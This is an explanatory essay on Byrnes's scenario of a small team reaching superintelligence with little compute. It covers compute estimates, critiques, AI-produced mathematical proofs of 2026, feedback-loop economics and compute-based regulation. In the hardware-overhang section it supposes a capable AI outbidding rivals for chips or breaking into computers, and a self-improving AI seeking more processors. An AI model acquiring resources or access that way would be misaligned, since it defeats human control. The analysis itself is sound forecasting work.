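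## Steven Byrnes's scenario: superintelligence from a small team

None of the small models that did well on ARC can pick up an unfamiliar subject the way a person does. Steven Byrnes thinks there is an undiscovered learning method that can, and that it will need very little compute. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, he describes how a small group could use it to go from an obscure research project to superintelligence in two years or less. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

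### The argument

The scenario depends on five premises:

1. A simpler and more general learning method than today's exists. The human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is the proof.
2. Language models lack this method, and no amount of extra training or supporting software will make up for it.
3. Once someone has found the method, training a human-level system from scratch will take about one gaming processor.
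4. Only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the method's first impressive result from superintelligence. (A person-year is one researcher's work for a year.)
5. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build such a system.

Byrnes expects this in "probably 5 to 25 years", or roughly between 2030 and 2050, but adds that nobody really knows. He points out that large language models went from nothing to GPT-4 between 2018 and 2023, even though their developers had to build huge data centres and train many specialists, neither of which his method would require.

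Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't think a sudden takeoff requires an AI that improves itself. Human researchers could make the last few improvements, because so little work would remain. The AI might then improve itself further, but by then it would already be far beyond human ability.

He defends some of these premises much more fully than others. He states the second as a belief and says he won't argue for it. One reader complained that the essay's most controversial claims rest on little more than his intuition.

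### What the brain shows

The cortex has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything it can do, from seeing to mathematics. Evolution changed the brain little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with this one design. The design must also fit in the human genome, which has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes of data. That is far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion connections.

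One objection is that evolution did much of the brain's training. A newborn's brain may contain the results of trial and error over millions of lifetimes, so a researcher who copied only the learning method would get a system that learns much less well. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned some things, such as the layout of the network and the settings that control learning, but he argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that a small team could probably recover these by experiment. The genome is small compared with a brain, but this supports his argument only modestly, because 750 megabytes could still hold a great many finely tuned details.

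Another reader made a different objection based on evolution. Evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method probably combines many separate inventions. If there are twenty, researchers who had found five would have a weaker AI, and the other fifteen could take years. Byrnes replied that a partial copy of the brain would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would find it impressive until it was nearly complete. Someone else compared this to copying a steam engine. Its inventors improved it step by step, but an engineer who copies a finished one piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in place. The comparison shows that researchers needn't retrace evolution's gradual path, but they could still take years to find the pieces.

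The results of rival network designs also count somewhat against the first premise. RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba all differ from the transformer, but they roughly match its performance without clearly beating it. One commenter concluded that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. He also quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. Another commenter replied that the bottleneck could lie in the whole approach, since these designs have a great deal in common. Byrnes doesn't answer this directly, but he expects a very different way of learning, to which today's curves of compute against performance won't apply. The rivals' results are a reason to doubt that a new network design alone will bring a large gain, but they are weaker evidence about new ways of learning.

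### How much compute is in a human lifetime?

Byrnes's gaming processor performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over a year, that comes to:

10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about a hundredth of what GPT-3's training took. The 10¹⁴ figure is also Byrnes's estimate of the most that human-level thought should require, and he gets it from the brain. He starts from a method that Joe Carlsmith used in a report on the brain's computing power:

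FLOP per second = connections × signals per connection per second × FLOP per signal

Carlsmith used 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, 0.1 to 1 signals a second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Multiplying these gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Byrnes prefers values near the bottom of each range. He thinks the true requirement could be lower still, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he doesn't derive that figure. His reason is that a programmer needs to reproduce only what the brain computes, not how its cells compute it. Similarly, a laptop needs far less computation to multiply two numbers directly than to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them.

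An estimate for a lifetime multiplies the rate by the number of seconds in, say, the first twenty years:

| Source of the estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP in 20 years | Time on one gaming processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's lowest values | 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 2 years |
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | 20 years |
| Carlsmith's highest values | 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 20,000 years |
| Forecasters on Metaculus | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 60,000 years |

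The last row gives the median of 108 forecasts, as of early 2023, of how much compute it will take to run an AI that matches people five years after the first one appears. Byrnes suspects that these forecasters assumed there would be no important new methods. A commenter on his 2025 essay put a human lifetime of computation at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as GPT-3's training used, and estimated that this much compute cost $200,000 in 2025 and would cost $30,000 five years later.

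The estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, which is the difference in scale between a hobby and a national project. They still give Byrnes some support, because the largest developers have already used more compute than most of the estimates allow for a human childhood. If a lifetime is the right comparison, those developers lack something other than compute, but we can conclude much less from the comparison if the total should also include evolution's work.

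Byrnes expects researchers to train the system on something like ten H100s in a couple of weeks, rather than on one processor over twenty years. At full speed, ten H100s perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 1.2 × 10²² in two weeks. That is a fifth of his figure for the computation a brain performs in its first twenty years, so he also assumes that developers can train a system more efficiently than children learn. Elsewhere in the essay, he says training will take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022, which comes to 2 × 10²² FLOP if he means GPT-4. At the commenter's prices, this would cost about $13,000.

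Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. In 2023 Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes he assumed for a gaming computer. A reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes raised his upper estimate to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit, but kept his overall conclusion. Jacob Cannell, another writer on the subject, thinks memory requirements mean training would take about 1,000 processors.

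The scenario could still hold if this estimate of training compute were much too low. Training that took a thousand processors a full year would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used, and a start-up could still afford it.

A more serious difficulty is that Byrnes's estimate describes a mature method. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer from early 2023 could *run* a human-level AI at human speed, once people have widely known how to build one for three years. He estimates the compute needed for training by analogy with people. Raising a twenty-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky has suggested that the corresponding ratio for today's AI is several hundred million, and Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap. If Karnofsky's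 ratio also applied to the new method, only large organisations could train such a system, but anyone with a leaked copy could run it.

### Would a weaker version come first?

The main objection to the fourth premise is Christiano's gradualism. He argues that before anyone can build a very good version of something, someone can usually build a slightly worse one. If the good version would be enormously valuable, the worse one is worth a lot too, so it attracts money and people. Those people find the easy improvements, and by the time the good version arrives, it is only a little better than what everyone already has. On this view, a method powerful enough to overtake the whole field would have drawn attention long before it could do so.

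Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be very profitable, as the historical record also suggests. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcases are a weak example, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve them. The chain reaction is a better one, but turning it into a weapon took a huge industrial effort.

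Byrnes's main answer is that the new method would have to learn from scratch. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing. He compares the new method to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that began with random moves and taught itself chess and Go. Until such a system passes the best language models, few people have a reason to use it or pay for it. By the time it does, it has already done most of the hard part of learning, and it could go on to pass human ability with more training, more processors and perhaps a few improvements. This argument implies that better language models would make a new method harder to notice, because it would have to improve further before it could do anything they couldn't.

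Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote the most detailed reply. He expects researchers to combine an early version of the new method with language models, which would make its benefits arrive gradually. He also sees no reason why a simple idea should mature quickly. Someone could explain the core of a modern language model in thirty pages, he says, but turning that core into today's models still took many years of work.

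Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. A person who hears an odd remark may ask what it means, whereas a language model in training learns to make the same remark in the same situation. Byrnes thinks that adding this kind of imitation to a brain-like system would interfere with understanding. Greenblatt answered that developers only need to find some way to use human data, and that people also learn a great deal from one another.

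Greenblatt's argument about scale is harder to answer. If a mature method needs one processor, a crude version a thousand times less efficient needs a thousand, and large companies have many more than that. He therefore expects someone with a big cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming processor. Byrnes had replied to a similar point in 2023 that researchers do far more experiments on small machines than on giant ones, and that a university group might push its method to human level on whatever it had instead of adapting it for a huge cluster. That could happen, but only if the group and everyone who had read its papers passed up an easy way to get there sooner.

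The two also draw different lessons from Go. Between its 15th and 40th hours of training, one version of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier relative of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best. Greenblatt thinks this makes the improvement look too easy. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute if developers choose the best network for each amount of compute. For AI more generally, he expects ten times the compute to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, the same improvement, about 5.5 standard deviations, would take roughly 40,000 times as much compute. A team that had reached a skilled human level with ten processors would need 400,000 to get there by scale alone, so it would have to rely on better methods.

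Byrnes's 0 to 30 person-years would go into those methods. In February 2026 he tried to support this estimate with the history of language models. He argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method since 2018 have improved training efficiency by perhaps a factor of ten. This suggests to him that researchers quickly get close to the limits of a new approach. The first version of his essay put the factor at three to five, but he raised it after readers objected. One listed more than a dozen newer techniques that his main source, Gundlach and colleagues, had not tested, and another suspected that their experiments were too small to detect some gains. Byrnes says the analogy isn't strong evidence either way.

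His own example shows how much else goes into making an approach work well. A program called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. As a rough guess, Byrnes splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He expects his new method to depend much less on data, but it would presumably still need the engineering.

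The fourth premise is also a problem for the small team. Thirty person-years would take ten people three years, longer than Byrnes's maximum of two. A company with a hundred researchers on the problem might finish in about four months, if they could divide the work. Near the low end of his range, the small team's disadvantage hardly matters, since the inventors might need only weeks.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI, a team with fewer than 32 H100s or the equivalent takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. This is narrower than Byrnes's scenario, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance of a less extreme surprise, in which AI suddenly jumps ahead by at least two years of ordinary progress before it can fully automate AI research.

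### Have language models stalled?

The second premise looks weaker in late 2026 than it did when Byrnes published his essay. He expected language models to remain everyday tools, like code editors and search engines, without becoming good enough to do research on their own. Since then their scores have kept rising, and METR has guessed that AI was behind most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a rapid series of results in mathematics. In May a language model settled a fairly well-known conjecture, in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and in October the company released hundreds of results at once.

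Byrnes's own test is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Success in mathematics doesn't show that language models are close to this, because a computer can check a proof, while a company's founder has to act for years on information that nobody can check in advance. Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The leading models also fell short when Epoch tried them on its own work in November.

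If this premise is false, the scenario probably fails even if Byrnes's other premises are all true, because language models would reach superintelligence first. A method that needs less compute might still appear afterwards, but the world would no longer be unprepared for it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, to answer people who say that someone would already have found a better method. A $1 million prize had not led to a proof, and he guessed that the problem was just hard. He added that a proof might be short and elegant, and that spending billions of dollars might or might not have produced one.

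On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Volunteers tested it with several independent programs and certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

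Byrnes's basic point stands. People badly wanted this proof and still went without it for 167 years, so not having found something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. But hard problems now seem less likely to stay unsolved for decades once people apply AI to them. An earlier attempt by Claude failed, although Anthropic reported that it raised the share of cases proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include this one, by the end of the year. If a better learning method exists, similar efforts might find it earlier than Byrnes expects.

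The proof is a poor example of a simple idea that everyone had missed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that one number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Mathematicians may later find a much shorter proof, but for now the case suggests that a problem can stay open because solving it takes an enormous amount of work.

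The proof isn't a clear example of a small team's work either. Very few people took part, but they used Claude, a model that only a company with a great deal of compute could have trained. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search for months and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This guidance means that the proof also doesn't meet Byrnes's standard of work without human help.

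The comparison between a proof and a learning method is limited because nine-tenths of a learning method may already be useful, unlike nine-tenths of a proof. Christiano's argument depends on this difference. A learning method that trains on a single processor would also take little compute to test, so a company with 100,000 processors could try a huge number of candidates, perhaps suggested by AI systems, and might well find the method before a small team did. Byrnes doubts that language models will discover it, but he says it hardly matters to him who does, because he is mainly worried about what happens next.

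### What the existing chips would add

Developers have built large data centres for language models, and a new method could use the same chips. Byrnes estimates that running one copy of a human-level system at human speed would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, a team with ten H100 processors could run about 100 copies, and a cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, with 2,048 processors, could run about 20,000. At $2 per processor-hour, the cluster would cost roughly $100,000 a day. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies.

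This hardware overhang would make the jump larger because the number of copies could grow two-hundredfold as soon as someone rented the cluster. Without spare chips, the number could grow only as fast as manufacturers could supply new ones, which would give rivals and governments time to react. The same chips could also speed up research or train a larger version of the system. Greenblatt guesses that a human brain ten times as large, once it had adapted to its size, would gain something like four standard deviations in IQ.

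The size of the overhang depends on the same uncertain estimates as the cost of training. If human-level thought takes the 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second that the Metaculus forecasters expected, the 2,048 processors could run only about seven copies. The jump would then be much smaller, and chip production would limit what followed.

Some people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2023, have argued that developing advanced AI sooner would be safer because the stock of chips grows every year. Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the overhang is already so large that hurrying would achieve little. By then, people had bought about 130,000 of the gaming processors he had in mind, and he thinks each could run a human-level system.

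Christiano hopes that earlier AI systems will reduce the overhang by putting the chips to profitable use, securing them against theft and driving up their rental price. Byrnes doesn't think this would be enough, because a much more capable system could outbid the earlier ones for chips or break into computers they had failed to protect. He says adding two or three intermediate generations wouldn't change this, because at least one step between them would still be very large. This argument relies on his fourth premise, because if progress came in many small steps, each new system would face rivals almost as capable as itself, and the companies running those rivals would already control most of the chips.

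Those companies could use a published method immediately, so a small team would have to keep its method secret until its system could obtain chips for itself. But Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results and code online.

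## AI systems as the source of new ideas

In Byrnes's scenario, a few people think of a method and processors carry it out. When AI systems do the thinking, new ideas also depend on compute. A model has to generate tokens to try an idea, and each token takes computation, so an organisation can buy more attempts at a problem by paying for more processor time. AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, and in some cases their developers published how much work the solutions took.

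### What the Navier–Stokes solution cost

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations that describe fluid motion allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that they do if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that can run programs and message one another) worked on the problem. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, having written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

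Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports OpenAI's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. That figure seems to include the other problems the agents tried, on which they wrote another 170 billion tokens. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million. At that price, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was closer to $1 million.

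A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its model. If the model uses a trillion parameters per token, generating 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as training GPT-3. The team of ten would need about eight years to generate that many tokens on its own processors.

People still made important decisions during the run. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful findings between groups of agents.

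OpenAI began the project on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had worked with AI tools for about a year and had shown in August that a smooth force can make the Euler equations break down. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI adopted their approach, while OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release. Either way, a company with enough compute heard a rumour and took four days to go further than two people had in about a year, which gives a small team with a promising idea good reason to keep it secret.

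### Cheaper results, and rivals with the same ones

Some problems can be solved with fewer than 10,000 agents. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be true at once. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves this with a faster method. An internal Claude model found the core of that method on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

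The table compares this with Navier–Stokes and with Claude's earlier partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, using GPT-6 Astra's price for all three.

| Result | Agents | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 130 billion | $6.5 million |
| Partial result on the Riemann hypothesis | about 60 | 31 million | $1,550 |
| Faster method for 3-SAT | undisclosed | 14 million | $700 |

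All three results came from internal models, so no one could have bought them at these prices. The prices leave out the cost of training the models and of the text the agents read. We also don't know how many other problems the 3-SAT model tried and failed to solve, and any failures would raise the cost per solved problem.

The 3-SAT result was cheap to produce and important to theorists, but it may have no practical use. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm at about the same time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

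Rivals have matched these results almost immediately. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of another well-known conjecture, VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. OpenAI released its own later the same day (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The two proofs give different bounds, so OpenAI probably didn't just copy Anthropic's. If a good model and enough compute can produce an insight, any other company with a similar model can probably produce it too, whether or not the first company publishes it.

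### A small team with a large developer's model

The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) got a comparable result without training a frontier model. In November it proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, which concerns how often a quantum computer has to read its input compared with an ordinary one. Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that an exponential advantage of this kind requires structure in the problem, so it can't occur on random inputs, which almost never have such structure.

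PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) states that the company ran its own research system on its own infrastructure, using a non-public Anthropic model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, says that one staff member, David Turturean, developed the system and that it produced a full proof on the third day of the run. AI models also wrote the first draft of the paper and the Lean version.

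Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had expected it to be true. He writes that the proof rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that most experts already doubted (Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). But he cared about the problem, and had blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

This is good evidence that a very small team can make a breakthrough quickly. It's much weaker evidence that such a team can do so with little compute, because the proof, like that of the Riemann hypothesis, depended on a large developer's model. PSI also needed Anthropic's permission to use the model. Anthropic could withdraw that permission, or run the same model on the same problem with far more processors.

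A team can sometimes produce new research with AI models that are already publicly available. Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, gave ordinary coding agents a topic, the relevant papers and an instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Some of the work came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on sale for almost two months. Most of the work looked like routine progress. The researchers found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but they estimate that checking everything would take them months. They argue that since anyone with access to current models can do this kind of research, no single company can control how fast it happens.

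### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

The consequences would be much larger if AI systems could do the same for AI research, with each model finding better ways to train the next on the same chips. This is Yudkowsky's feedback loop, and economists have tried to work out how strong it would have to be.

The main obstacle to AI systems speeding up their own progress is that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of training methods and the research effort behind them have each roughly tripled every year. They infer that each tripling of efficiency triples the effort needed to keep up the pace. If the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed, better models have to supply that extra effort.

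A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch's capability index. For the next threefold gain to come as quickly, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, so each point would have to add about 15%. The real figure was lower when the paper was written. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on how fast engineers worked. If Anthropic's staff are right that Claude has since made them four times as productive, each point added about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At that rate, seven points multiply effort by only 1.8, and each further tripling of efficiency would take longer than the last.

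Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But they expect each point to become more valuable as models improve. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before. This could happen even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because AI can speed up research while still depending on the company to keep adding chips and staff.

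An experiment by METR suggests that AI agents run out of good research ideas early. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors' work on this task costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run, published in July, and newer models may keep improving the training for longer.

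### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. A company could run a million AI researchers and still have to wait for the results of its experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a recent model of the feedback loop, omits this limit by design and covers only when AI thinking can replace human thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

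They use a standard formula from economics. If *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour, human or artificial, and both matter equally, the effective research effort is:

*F* = (½ *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ, called the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of compute with more thought. If σ is below 1, it eventually can't. The difference becomes enormous when labour grows and compute stays at 1:

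| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, adding AI researchers can at most double the research effort, no matter how many are added. An explosive acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as methods improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because human researchers could then have caused such an acceleration without AI.

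One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other, uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As wages rose and compute got cheaper, these companies used much more compute per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. This suggests that compute and labour replace each other easily.

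Whitfill and Wu then changed the unit from a FLOP to an experiment close to the size of the company's best model, and got the opposite result. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while the best models use a thousand times as much of it. An experiment at the new scale then costs a hundred times more than one at the old scale. In the data, the cost of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that more researchers couldn't replace the experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments grows with it.

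The two estimates disagree because researchers don't know whether experiments have to grow along with the best models. The data are too limited to settle the question. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. If the true ratio varied much, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices another way. It also changed when they accounted for the size of training runs, though it should have stayed about the same.

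Better prediction from small tests could relax the limit. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts full-size results, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. A one-off gain of this kind wouldn't change whether an explosion is possible, according to Whitfill and Wu, but AI systems that kept getting better at such predictions might. These predictions are difficult, though. In Ricursive's experience with Ripple, one change that helped its small models didn't help at 4 billion parameters.

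### When better methods have to wait for hardware

Training compute could also limit the loop, even if experiments cost nothing. The usual assumption is that capability *C* equals the quality of methods *A* multiplied by training compute *T*, so better methods help without limit. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case, based on the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale:

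*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here a method pays off only up to the amount of compute available to use it. Suppose a laboratory has 10 units of training compute and hands its research over to AI:

| Quality of methods, *A* | Training compute, *T* | *C* = *A* × *T* | *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
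| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last column, the AI researchers double the laboratory's capability but then raise it no further, although their methods become another hundred times better. Capability stays at *T*², or 100, until the laboratory gets more chips. Doubling the compute from 10 to 20 then quadruples capability, because the laboratory can use more of what its AI researchers have already discovered.

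A small team with little compute would be at a disadvantage. If it had 10 units of compute and a rival had 1,000, and both knew the best methods, the rival's capability would be 10,000 times greater. A self-improving AI with little compute would also stall until it obtained more processors.

The formula is a simplification because it assumes that no method can make better use of a fixed amount of compute. An AI system that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would have a strong reason to look for such a method. Still, the model shows that automating AI research isn't enough by itself to make capability rise without limit.

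### Why mathematics may be a poor guide

Mathematics suits AI systems because ruling out a wrong idea costs so little. When Claude first attempted the Riemann hypothesis, it tried 650 ideas and none worked. Those failures and the later attempt that produced the partial result together used the 31 million tokens in the table, which cost about $1,550.

Testing 650 ideas for training a frontier model would take far more compute than checking 650 proofs in Lean. If each test used a thousandth of GPT-5's training compute, all 650 would use about two-thirds of it. Some of the results would also fail to carry over to full-size models, a problem that proofs accepted by Lean don't have.

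Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents ran into a similar limit. They wrote drafts and proofs in five areas, but in a sixth, which needed laboratory work, they could only propose experiments for someone else to carry out.

Some AI research resembles mathematics in that success is easy to recognise. AI systems should be good at making programs run faster, for example, because a speedup is easy to check. But Cunningham and colleagues expect such gains to come in bursts that then run out. If two stages of training take an hour each and AI makes one of them a hundred times faster, the total falls only from 120 minutes to just under 61. Further progress then depends on the other stage, which may need large experiments to improve.

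They also consider how a system good only at easily checked work might get past this limit. While trying to improve its scores, it could come across a method that learns from far less data, like the one Byrnes expects. If training with that method also took few processors, the shortage of compute for experiments would matter much less.

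## Compute in law: training thresholds and chip export controls

A powerful learning method that needed few processors would also fall outside most laws on advanced AI. Europe, California and New York put their heaviest duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. The United States also limits which countries can buy the best chips. In June 2026, though, the American government restricted two models by name because of what they could do.

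### Why regulators chose compute

Sastry and colleagues made their case for regulating compute in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Their main reasons were that large clusters are hard to hide and that few companies make the chips.

Large training runs often take place in data centres that can draw more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the advanced chips that specialist manufacturers produce for other firms. It relied on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. The owner of a chip can stop others from using it, but anyone can copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

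Before a training run starts, a developer can work out how much compute it will take from the planned size of the model and the amount of training text. Developers can test what a model can do only once it exists. The scaling laws gave regulators a reason to care about compute, because models trained with more of it were generally more capable.

Sastry and colleagues also considered regulating only the use of AI, but thought this would not prevent the worst harms, because a single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips and thieves can steal the model. Regulators therefore have to start with training, which takes far more hardware. In Byrnes's scenario this difference disappears, since one gaming processor is enough for both training and use.

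They also acknowledged that some data centres could be underground or inside factories, that better algorithms and chips would make any fixed limit less effective, and that a specialised model could be dangerous with little compute. They advised governments to review the controls periodically.

### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A run of that size would cost about $17 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP. The article came into force on 2 August 2025, according to an annotated copy of *Article 51*, and the official text of July 2026 keeps the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

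A lower compute threshold helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives it as 10²³ FLOP, together with an ability to generate language, images or video and to do a wide range of tasks. The threshold is only a guide, and models on either side can be exceptions.

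Developers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, help the companies that build on their models, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data. According to *EU AI Act*, an unofficial guide, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

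The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. A small team's breakthrough could therefore fall under the Act, but officials would first have to find out about it, whereas a developer that crosses the threshold has to notify them.

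### The American thresholds

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European one. Developers planning to cross it had to tell the government about their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10²³. The lower threshold was meant to cover the specialised, low-compute models that worried Sastry and colleagues. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two US states have since adopted the 10²⁶ figure.

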